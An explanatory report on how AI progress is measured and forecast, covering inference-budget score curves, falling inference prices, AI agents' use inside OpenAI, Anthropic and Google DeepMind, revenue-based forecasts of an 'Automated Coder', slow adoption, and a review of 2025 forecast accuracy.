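Even when the budgets are reported, there are several correct ways to say how much better the new model is. It leads by 20 points at $1 and by 15 points at $100, and it reaches 60% at a hundredth of the old model's cost. At 75% there may be no cost to compare, because the old model might not reach that score at any budget. A single score is enough only where scores barely change with budget.

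### What a larger budget buys

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured such curves for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI. They ran all six on five benchmarks and added earlier results, mostly from other models, on two cybersecurity tests. Each model tried every task ten times. The software reported whether each submitted answer was correct in half of the runs and only confirmed saving it in the rest.

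A run on the main benchmarks could use 5 to 30 million tokens and submit up to 999 answers. When the text grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The table compares these budgets with the largest that testers typically use. Its last column divides the gain by the base-10 logarithm of the budget increase, so that gains can be compared across benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
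|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's raw gain was small, but its token budget increased by only 37%. Its curve was still rising steeply at the limit, and all six models were still improving. On HealthBench, a 625-fold increase in tokens made hardly any difference. The FrontierMath result is the least certain because the sample had only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, and the gain varied widely between models.

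McFadyen and colleagues also analyzed how newer models improved on six benchmarks, including one of the cybersecurity tests. On all six, newer models solved tasks that older ones couldn't, and on five they solved the tasks within their reach more consistently. They used significantly fewer tokens per solved task on only four. Newer models therefore did more than match the old scores with fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones, so a test with a small fixed budget would miss part of the progress. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range.

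The large-budget scores are generous in one respect, because a task counts as solved if any submitted answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the model got automatic feedback on whether it was right, but only 9.3 points when it didn't. A programmer with good automatic tests can give a model that kind of feedback, but someone asking a hard medical question usually can't.

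### A proof by 10,000 agents

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work by one agent.

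The proof still counts as frontier capability, as long as the record includes how many agent-hours it took. A solution that takes 880,000 agent-hours is not evidence that one agent could solve a similar problem in an afternoon.

A useful check is whether an older model could have done the same with the same budget. Suppose that agents work independently, each with a probability p of finding a proof, and that software can recognize a correct one. The chance that at least one of k agents succeeds is

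1 − (1 − p)^k

If 10,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. With the same number of agents running an older model, each with a 1 in a million chance, it is 1%. The number of agents is the same, so the difference comes entirely from the model.

The formula doesn't account for real agents' ability to divide up the work and build on one another's results. Using more agents is also not always better than letting one work longer. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

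The calculation also assumes a reliable way to recognize a correct answer. On October 6, OpenAI released further mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with formal proofs. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day after a sign error undermined an argument, and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Producing many candidate proofs takes a lot of computing power, but unless the proofs are checked, they don't show that the system can solve the problems.

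Agent-hours may also leave out some of the help the system had. Live Science reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the central idea came from people, the result would still show what the agents could do with it, but not that they could have found it themselves.

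### The price of a fixed score

Score curves can also show how the price of reaching a given score changes over time. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price that any provider charged. Prices per token alone can mislead, because a reasoning model may cost less per token but generate so many tokens that each answer costs more.

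They then fitted the equation

ln(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × t

where t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). The coefficient c shows how the price changes when the score stays the same. A value of −1.67, for instance, means that the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

That estimate is for GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and its 90% interval runs from 2.4 to 11.5. The price fell 11.7-fold a year (5.3 to 25.9) on a set of mathematics problems. The estimate for the programming test SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold a year, but it comes from only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that the price rose.

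These declines are much steeper than the 24.5% a year that Bontadini and colleagues found for leading labs' token prices. Their figure doesn't include the saving when a small new model matches last year's best one.

To estimate how much of the decline came from better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep profit margins low. The price of reaching a fixed score with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Hardware costs fell about 30% a year, and dividing that out leaves a roughly 3-fold yearly decline from better algorithms.

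The factor of 3 depends heavily on which models are in the sample. The main estimates exclude any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and price. Among all open-weight models, the price of a fixed GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the fall in hardware costs alone would explain. The factor of 3 therefore describes the price decline for buyers who always pick the best deal, not for the typical model.

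A falling price can greatly increase use without any advance in what the best system can do. Suppose a law firm would pay up to $3 to have a contract checked, but a good enough model costs $10 per contract, so the firm buys nothing. A year later the price has fallen fivefold to $2, and the firm starts sending in all its contracts. Its use goes from nothing to thousands of requests, although AI could already check contracts the year before.

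A lower price raises the score a user can get for $1 but doesn't change the maximum score. If the company lowers the price by accepting a smaller profit, the curve of score against dollars shifts, but the curve of score against tokens doesn't. A new model that needs fewer tokens shifts both curves. Recording dollars and tokens separately lets readers tell a discount from a technical improvement.

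Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This cost can rise even while the price of inference falls. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next gain in performance needs 100 times as much of it, setting the record costs ten times as much.

Part of the measured progress on benchmarks reflects higher spending. Among models that offered the best score for their price, scores on GPQA Diamond rose about half as fast after controlling for cost. The effect was much smaller on the mathematics and programming tests. Among only the seven models that set GPQA records, controlling for cost made no difference. Seven models are too few to separate the effect of time from that of cost, so "half" is a rough estimate from one benchmark.

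### From customers to the next model

Use can also raise capability later, because the revenue it brings in pays for research. Fogelson and colleagues point out that companies can keep increasing their training compute exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it, and so far it has. Developers also learn from customers' requests where a model fails, and they can use some of those requests as training data.

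Customers compete with researchers for chips, and by 2025 serving customers accounted for about half of OpenAI's computing costs. A surge in demand can therefore slow experiments at first and speed them up later, if the company spends the revenue on more hardware rather than, say, advertising.

### AI at work inside the labs

A lab's own staff can turn use into capability more directly by having AI agents write code, run experiments and look for faults. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives figures for this work up to August. The Rundown AI gives the main October results from OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026).

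| Measure at OpenAI | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 human hours that agents completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |

Spending per researcher roughly quadrupled in two months, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users were far above the median, at up to $23,000 a day. The dollar figures are what outside customers would pay for the same tokens, not what OpenAI pays to produce them.

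Spending and running time measure how much the lab uses its agents. An agent that runs a useless experiment overnight adds to both. OpenAI lists agent use as an input to research. The outputs it lists include lines of code, experiments and a capability index called the OpenAI ECI. Of these, only the index measures how good the resulting models are.

The success rates are closer to a measure of capability, but they don't come from a fixed test. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and their choices changed between March and October. Those changes could have a large effect on the overall success rate, because agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only about 25% of complex coding for inference. If researchers had at first delegated only the coding and later made the checks 39% of the total, the success rate would have risen from about 25% to 46% with the same model.

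Researchers' choice of tasks could also have hidden progress. OpenAI reported that by August they were handing over longer and higher-level work, and harder tasks lower the success rate. If researchers also spent more on each task, part of the gain came from the extra spending rather than from a better model. Rerunning a fixed set of March's tasks with October's model, at March's budget, would separate these effects.

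How independently an agent works also matters. In data up to July, OpenAI found that over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. An agent that finishes a task with two corrections from an expert may save a lot of time, but the expert still has to be available.

### Why faster coding may not speed up research

Uplift on one kind of work is usually larger than uplift on the whole project. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of the time needed to improve a model, and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes 60% + 4% = 64% of the original time, so it goes only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast. For this reason, OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its figures for agent use. Computing power is another limit, and an increase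 in it may also explain why OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August.

The amount of code that AI writes is weak evidence of faster progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put AI's share of the company's code at about 80%, but notes that the evidence on productivity is much more contested. A share of code can't exceed 100%, however good the models become, and routine lines count the same as important ones.

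Epoch AI tried to estimate how much human effort such code would have taken. It studied 41 main contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had language models judge how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of work by this estimate, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something simpler.

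Interviews at OpenAI give some evidence that AI now contributes ideas as well as labor. Researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' research judgment. These are recollections from people inside the company, so they can't show how much later GPT-6.2 Astra would have arrived without Codex.

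Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take a person, but it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

METR's October study is better evidence of faster progress. It found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as before. The Rundown AI reports that METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR measured the rate of capability growth but had to judge why it rose, because it had no comparison group of researchers working without AI. It also measured progress on clearly defined tasks, which may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

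In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, which may explain why so much AI-written code had so little effect on the pace of progress.

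The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. Suppose that without AI the index would have slowed from 10 points a year to 7, because the remaining improvements were harder to find, and that help from AI made up the other 3. The index would show no acceleration, although AI was responsible for nearly a third of the gain. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of work that came too late for the October report.

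The October report is still the stronger evidence for the period it covers, because it includes a capability index and a count of code changes. It also attributes the one above-trend result, from the Gemini 4 Argon model, to more computing power and organizational investment rather than to AI's help. To measure AI's contribution directly, the company would have to assign similar research projects to teams with and without AI agents and compare how much each team improved the model.

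## Inferring capability from use, and use from capability

Outsiders can rarely compare research teams that have AI with teams that don't, so many judge the pace of progress from figures that companies publish, above all revenue. They reason that if customers pay ten times as much for AI as they did last year, the models must have improved a great deal. Sceptics rely on the same link between capability and use. They argue that if AI could do a firm's work, the firm would soon be using it, so AI must not be able to do the work of the many firms that don't use it, which are still the majority.

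### Does revenue track capability?

The argument from revenue assumes that customers pay for AI in proportion to what it can do and that everything else affecting revenue changes steadily. If both assumptions are true, a forecaster can infer the growth of capability from a lab's revenue.

There are good reasons to trust payments as evidence of capability. A lab may tune a model to do well on a benchmark, but customers try it on their own work, including messy jobs that no test covers, and many can cancel within a month or move to a competitor.

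Payment isn't proportional to ability, though. A model that reads 80% of a firm's invoices correctly may be worthless to it, because someone still has to check them all. At 99.9%, the firm can stop checking. A lab could improve its models for two years without earning anything from such firms, then sign up most of them within months. Competition can also hold revenue down. A reader commented on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that capability can rise indefinitely while revenue stays low if several labs offer models of similar quality.

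The steadiness premise requires only that other influences on revenue change at a constant rate, so it is easier to meet than it sounds. If new customers alone multiply revenue by 1.5 every year, revenue growth overstates capability growth by that factor each year, and a forecaster can correct for it. The correction becomes unreliable if the factor changes.

EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares paid use of the routing service OpenRouter in the weeks of January 5 and November 16, 2026. Token use grew 44-fold and the average price per token fell by 83%, so spending grew 7.6-fold. But in the latest four-week comparison, token use rose by 39% and spending hardly changed. The price elasticity of demand, which relates growth in use to the fall in price, dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth.

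Kedrosky's *Chart of the Day* (2026) describes this elasticity as falling closer to zero. The important value is 1, at which extra use exactly offsets the lower price and spending stays flat. At zero, spending would fall as fast as prices. OpenRouter is a small part of the market, but a forecaster who judged capability by its customers' spending would have concluded that progress had stopped in the autumn of 2026, when METR found progress speeding up at Anthropic.

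### The AI Futures Project's revenue method

The AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has turned the argument into a forecasting method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters model the growth of effective compute, so they need to know how much of it an Automated Coder requires. They used to estimate this from METR's time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In August 2026 they added two other ways to estimate it, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

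For the revenue method, they fit an exponential curve that relates the ECI to the annualized revenue of the leading model developer. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. They extend the curve and guess how much revenue the leading company would have when it first achieved an Automated Coder. The curve then gives the ECI score that goes with that revenue:

ECI needed = ECI now + 15 × log₁₀(revenue at the threshold ÷ revenue now)

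In their model, the ECI stood at 161 in August and was rising by 15 points a year. Suppose the leading company had annualized revenue of $50 billion, and a forecaster guessed that a company with an Automated Coder would have $500 billion. The ECI would have to reach 176, which would take a year. If the guess were $5 trillion, the ECI would have to reach 191, which would take two years. We can't tell from past data which guess is better, because no company has yet had an Automated Coder.

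Relating revenue to the ECI rather than to the date allows a revenue forecast to account for slower data center construction or for AI speeding up AI research. Either would change the capability forecast, and the revenue forecast would change with it. Extrapolating revenue by date would miss both effects.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as the share of computing power that a lab devotes to customers and the profit it makes on serving them. Even if those stayed fixed, they note, revenue might not be an exponential function of the ECI. They try to allow for these weaknesses by judgment. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they expect a slowdown and use five- to sevenfold as their median for the current rate. If the ECI rises 15 points a year, revenue would then grow tenfold for every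 18 to 21 points instead of every 15.

Anthropic's later results didn't show that slowdown. Digital Journal's *Anthropic says revenue surged 1100 percent ahead of IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. On the fitted curve, that rise corresponds to about 16 ECI points. The ECI record rose by 12.5 points from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which corresponds to a 6.8-fold increase in revenue. The remaining factor of 1.8 could reflect customers won from OpenAI or extra server capacity. Anthropic's models may also have improved by more than the record did, because they started below the record, which OpenAI held in August 2025.

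### Why the forecasters prefer uplift

Lifland and colleagues give the most weight to coding uplift, mainly because the level that corresponds to an Automated Coder is clearer. In a simplified version of their model, they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the median in their full model, adds less than four months, while a tenfold change in the revenue threshold moves the date by a year.

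The uplift method's weak point is its starting value. A METR study found that AI sped up programmers by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, the average answer was a factor of 4. With Kokotajlo's other estimates, an uplift of 1.2 puts the Automated Coder 33 months away, and an uplift of 4 puts it at 13 months. Revenue is much easier to measure than uplift, and time horizons measure coding ability more directly than revenue does.

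Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same date, and became somewhat more confident as a result. But the methods share one model of how effective compute grows, and the same three people chose the inputs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing them, though they admit they may have been biased toward their existing views.

Revenue played little part when the group brought its forecasts sharply forward in November. The simple extrapolations in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) all start from evidence from inside the labs rather than from revenue. This evidence includes reported uplift, the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and above all METR's October study.

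### Any two exponentials fit each other

Even a perfect fit between revenue and the ECI would be weak evidence that one drives the other. Suppose the ECI, E, rises along a straight line over time t, and so does the logarithm of revenue, R:

E = a + gt

log₁₀R = b + ht

Solving the equation for E to get t, and substituting the result into the equation for revenue, gives

log₁₀R = b + (h ÷ g)(E − a)

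If the ECI rises by 15 points a year and revenue grows tenfold a year, revenue plotted on a log scale against the ECI will form a straight line, rising tenfold per 15 points, whether or not capability has any effect on revenue. The number of players of a fast-growing video game would fit the ECI just as well, with a different slope.

Researchers who study the cost of technology have known about this problem for decades. Many products get cheaper as factories make more of them, and a common explanation is that manufacturers learn from experience. In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that if total production grows exponentially while cost falls exponentially, cost plotted against production on logarithmic scales is a straight line even if experience plays no role. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested competing formulas for predicting the costs of 62 technologies. A formula based on total production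 did best, but one based only on the date did almost as well because production had usually grown exponentially.

To tell a causal link from a shared trend, a researcher has to look for departures from the trend. If capability drives revenue, an unusually large rise in the ECI should come before an unusually large rise in revenue.

Comparing labs at a single date also removes the trend. In Stanford HAI's figures for early 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was 58 times xAI's. On the fitted curve, that ratio corresponds to a gap of 26 ECI points, which would put xAI's best model at about the level of GPT-4, released in March 2023, but xAI's model was far better than GPT-4. Lifland and colleagues fitted their curve only to the leading company, so the comparison doesn't refute the curve. But it suggests that a lab can lose most of the market by being slightly behind, or by being worse at sales,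 so the leader's revenue depends partly on its rivals.

### If diffusion stops

Suppose that part of each tenfold rise in revenue came from AI's spread to new customers, and that this spread then stops because everyone who wants AI has it. If diffusion contributed a factor of 3, capability contributed the other 3.3. From then on, 15 ECI points bring only a 3.3-fold rise, and a further hundredfold rise needs

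15 × log₁₀(100) ÷ log₁₀(10 ÷ 3) = 57 points

The original curve gives 30. At 15 points a year, the hundredfold rise takes 3.8 years instead of 2. The result depends heavily on how much of the past growth came from diffusion:

| Part of each tenfold rise due to diffusion | Part due to capability | ECI points for a further hundredfold rise | Years at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 10 | 30 | 2.0 |
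| × 2 | × 5 | 43 | 2.9 |
| × 3 | × 3.3 | 57 | 3.8 |
| × 5 | × 2 | 100 | 6.6 |

Anyone who uses revenue to track capability would make the opposite mistake. In the third row, revenue now grows 3.3-fold a year, which corresponds to about 8 ECI points a year on the old curve. Capability growth would therefore seem to have slowed by almost half, even though capability was still rising by 15 points a year.

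### Would firms soon use AI that could do the work?

The sceptics' argument is logically valid, but its conclusion depends on the premise that firms would adopt capable AI soon. Firms do have reasons to adopt it quickly. A firm that cuts its costs can undercut its competitors, and firms can use AI over the internet connection that nearly every office already has.

Non-use is stronger evidence that AI lacks a capability when adoption is normally fast. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI can do an industry's work, and the industry would never adopt AI that can't. If the industry has a 90% chance of adopting capable AI within a year, then a year without adoption lowers the probability that AI is capable from 50% to 9%. If the chance of adoption is only 10% a year, the probability falls to 47% after one year without adoption and is still 26% after ten.

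Electric motors spread slowly through American factories. Thomas Edison's company opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half, as the economic historian Paul David recounted in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all its machines through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one large motor saved little. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because engineers could then design lighter single-story buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Owners of serviceable older factories had little reason to rebuild them.

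The fact that a firm doesn't use AI is better evidence about what AI is worth to it at today's prices than about what AI can do. Few factories used electric motors in 1899, but it would have been wrong to conclude that motors couldn't run a factory. The price of electricity fell substantially after about 1914, so the factories that held out in 1899 faced higher prices than they did when they later switched. Their refusal was good evidence that electricity wasn't yet worth the cost of rebuilding.

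*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites an expert survey with median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labor. The review treats the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but respondents were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption in both cases. The 69-year gap therefore mostly shows how much answers depend on question wording, rather than how far use lags behind capability.

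### The slowdown debate of June 2026

An argument about AI's finances can easily turn into one about its capability. In *AI Is Slowing Down*, Zitron (2026) argued that AI needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to sustain itself. He estimated that 190 gigawatts of planned data centers, at $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt, would cost $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion. Multiplying those figures gives $15 trillion to $19 trillion, though developers may well cancel many of the planned data centers.

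Zitron also pointed to customers who were limiting their spending. According to The Context's *Is AI Progress Slowing Down?*, these included Uber, which capped employees at $1,500 a month, and Brex, a financial technology company, which allowed engineers $500 a week and other staff $5. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that a senior Uber executive saw no clear link between token use and more useful features for consumers.

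Some readers took the essay as evidence that models had stopped improving. The Context points out that Zitron claimed revenue growth was slowing, and that METR's measurements showed capability growing faster than earlier estimates had suggested.

Uber's experience later that summer also suggests that spending caps are poor evidence of capability. Fortune (2026) reports that the company quadrupled the number of employees using frontier AI tools while its costs fell. It made better use of stored prompts, changed the default model and showed engineers what their use cost. Someone looking only at Uber's spending would have concluded that the company was losing interest in AI.

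Zitron has been wrong before about where a technology business was heading. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checked a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. This error is a reason to check Zitron's forecasts carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether customers will pay enough to cover the cost of the data centers.

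### More code, few more releases

Software is a good place to test how far ability at one task translates into finished work, because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They combined public activity with Microsoft's records of AI use to see when each developer adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

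They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. A comparison with people in the same year who seemed not to use AI would have been less reliable, because some of them were probably using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of all three kinds of tool:

| Output | Level compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | × 17.3 |
| Files changed | × 3.9 |
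| Commits (saved sets of changes) | × 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | × 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | × 1.5 |
| Releases | × 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180% but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing review. In a simple version with two equally important inputs,

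output = ((code⁻³ + review⁻³) ÷ 2)^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1 and review stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

The gains shrink again when the software reaches the public. The number of new apps rose on the Apple and Google app stores and the Chrome Web Store, and changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data fit both explanations.

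Developers choose when to adopt a tool, and some may do so just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and found no difference in trends before adoption, which reduces this problem but can't rule it out. The study also leaves out most software that companies build for their own use, where AI may have had a different effect.

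The number of software releases seriously understates how much AI can do for a programmer, partly because people still have to review the code. But this human bottleneck is partly a limit of AI too. If an agent could review code as reliably as an experienced engineer, a company could let it, and releases would rise. The small effect on releases is therefore weak evidence about AI's ability to write code, but better evidence about its ability to take over the whole job.

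### Organizations or ability?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast AI changes society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on progress in capability. They therefore expect firms to adopt even very good AI slowly.

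The main example Kapoor and colleagues give is medicine. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether institutions can remove this bottleneck safely, for instance by testing drugs partly in computer simulations. Many people who notice such a bottleneck don't ask this, either because they think superintelligence will remove it or because they want to keep existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues think some delays are unwise, and they criticize resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also want society to become more resilient to AI's risks, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

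One reply is that benchmarks overstate usable ability, so some of the delay blamed on organizations comes from the models' limits. A test usually has clear instructions and an automatic score, whereas a manager's request may be vague and its result hard to judge. Kapoor and colleagues accept much of this. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

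Workplaces with few organizational obstacles help separate the two explanations. OpenAI's researchers have generous access to agents and strong reasons to use them, yet in October 2026 the agents still couldn't complete most of the researchers' two- to four-hour tasks unaided. Regulation or reluctant managers can hardly explain that, so the agents' limited ability must account for much of it. But the success rate had doubled since March, which is faster than a hospital or bank with a yearly budget and a long approval process could have changed its procedures. Both explanations are probably right, to degrees that vary between workplaces.

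Different causes of delay also lead to different forecasts. If work is delayed because people have to check AI's output, better models can remove the delay, and use could rise suddenly. A better drug-design model won't shorten a delay that comes from following patients for three years to look for side effects.

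## What scored forecasts show

A forecast of AI progress can go wrong in two ways. The forecaster may misjudge the series itself, for example by expecting revenue to triple when it grows fivefold, or may treat one series as if it were another, for example by predicting law firms' use of AI from its scores on a bar exam. Both mistakes can produce the same wrong number, so telling them apart requires some record of the forecaster's reasoning.

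### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict where AI would stand at the end of that year. According to Epoch AI's analysis of the 421 responses, almost three-quarters of respondents had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

The last column of the table divides the rise that the median respondent expected by the rise that happened.

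| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Expected share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

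The starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath come from o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. About a third of respondents had answered by then, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

Epoch AI concludes that the group was mostly right about benchmarks. Two of the five median forecasts were almost exact, while the other three missed by 7 to 20 points, one too high and two too low. The biggest miss was on revenue, which was nearly twice the forecast.

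The revenue error seems to have come from extrapolating past revenue growth. Only 33 people explained their revenue forecasts, but many of them seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before. Epoch AI doesn't mention any who based their forecasts on test scores.

The forecasters also started from an outdated figure. The survey's $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the true total was around $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so on a logarithmic scale the outdated figure explains nearly half of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold rather than 3.4-fold.

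On two other questions, some respondents did reason from one quantity to another. Some expected low published scores on Cybench because a high score would suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks, which a lab might not want to advertise. They were partly predicting what labs would publish, not just what models could do. Respondents also forecast what share of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, but the share rose only from about 0.4% to 0.6%. A handful of those who forecast much higher numbers expected job losses and safety worries to alarm the public, which comes closer to using capability to predict public attention.

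Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. Benchmark forecasts may also not capture what people disagree about. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expects advanced AI much sooner than Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Epoch AI attributes much of that difference to how much weight each gives to benchmark progress, so they could agree on every score in the table and still disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive.

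### Cotra's review of her own forecasts

The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey but forecast revenue of only $17 billion. In a review for the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been much too pessimistic on revenue and too optimistic on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where, a week after she answered, o3 raised the record from about 2% to 24%.

Cotra realized that she must have reached her forecast of about $17 billion by multiplying the survey's starting figure by a growth rate. Applying that rate to the corrected starting figure gives about $24 billion, roughly a fifth too low. She had at first thought that she misread the question as asking for the labs' total revenue in 2025, which was very close to $17 billion, rather than their annualized revenue in December. But a misreading would not have affected a forecast calculated from the starting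 figure.

This too was an error about one series. The evidence is fairly good because Cotra describes her method, though she reconstructed it a year later. The directions of her errors also fit this explanation. She overestimated benchmark scores, so if she had derived revenue from them, her revenue forecast would probably have been too high as well.

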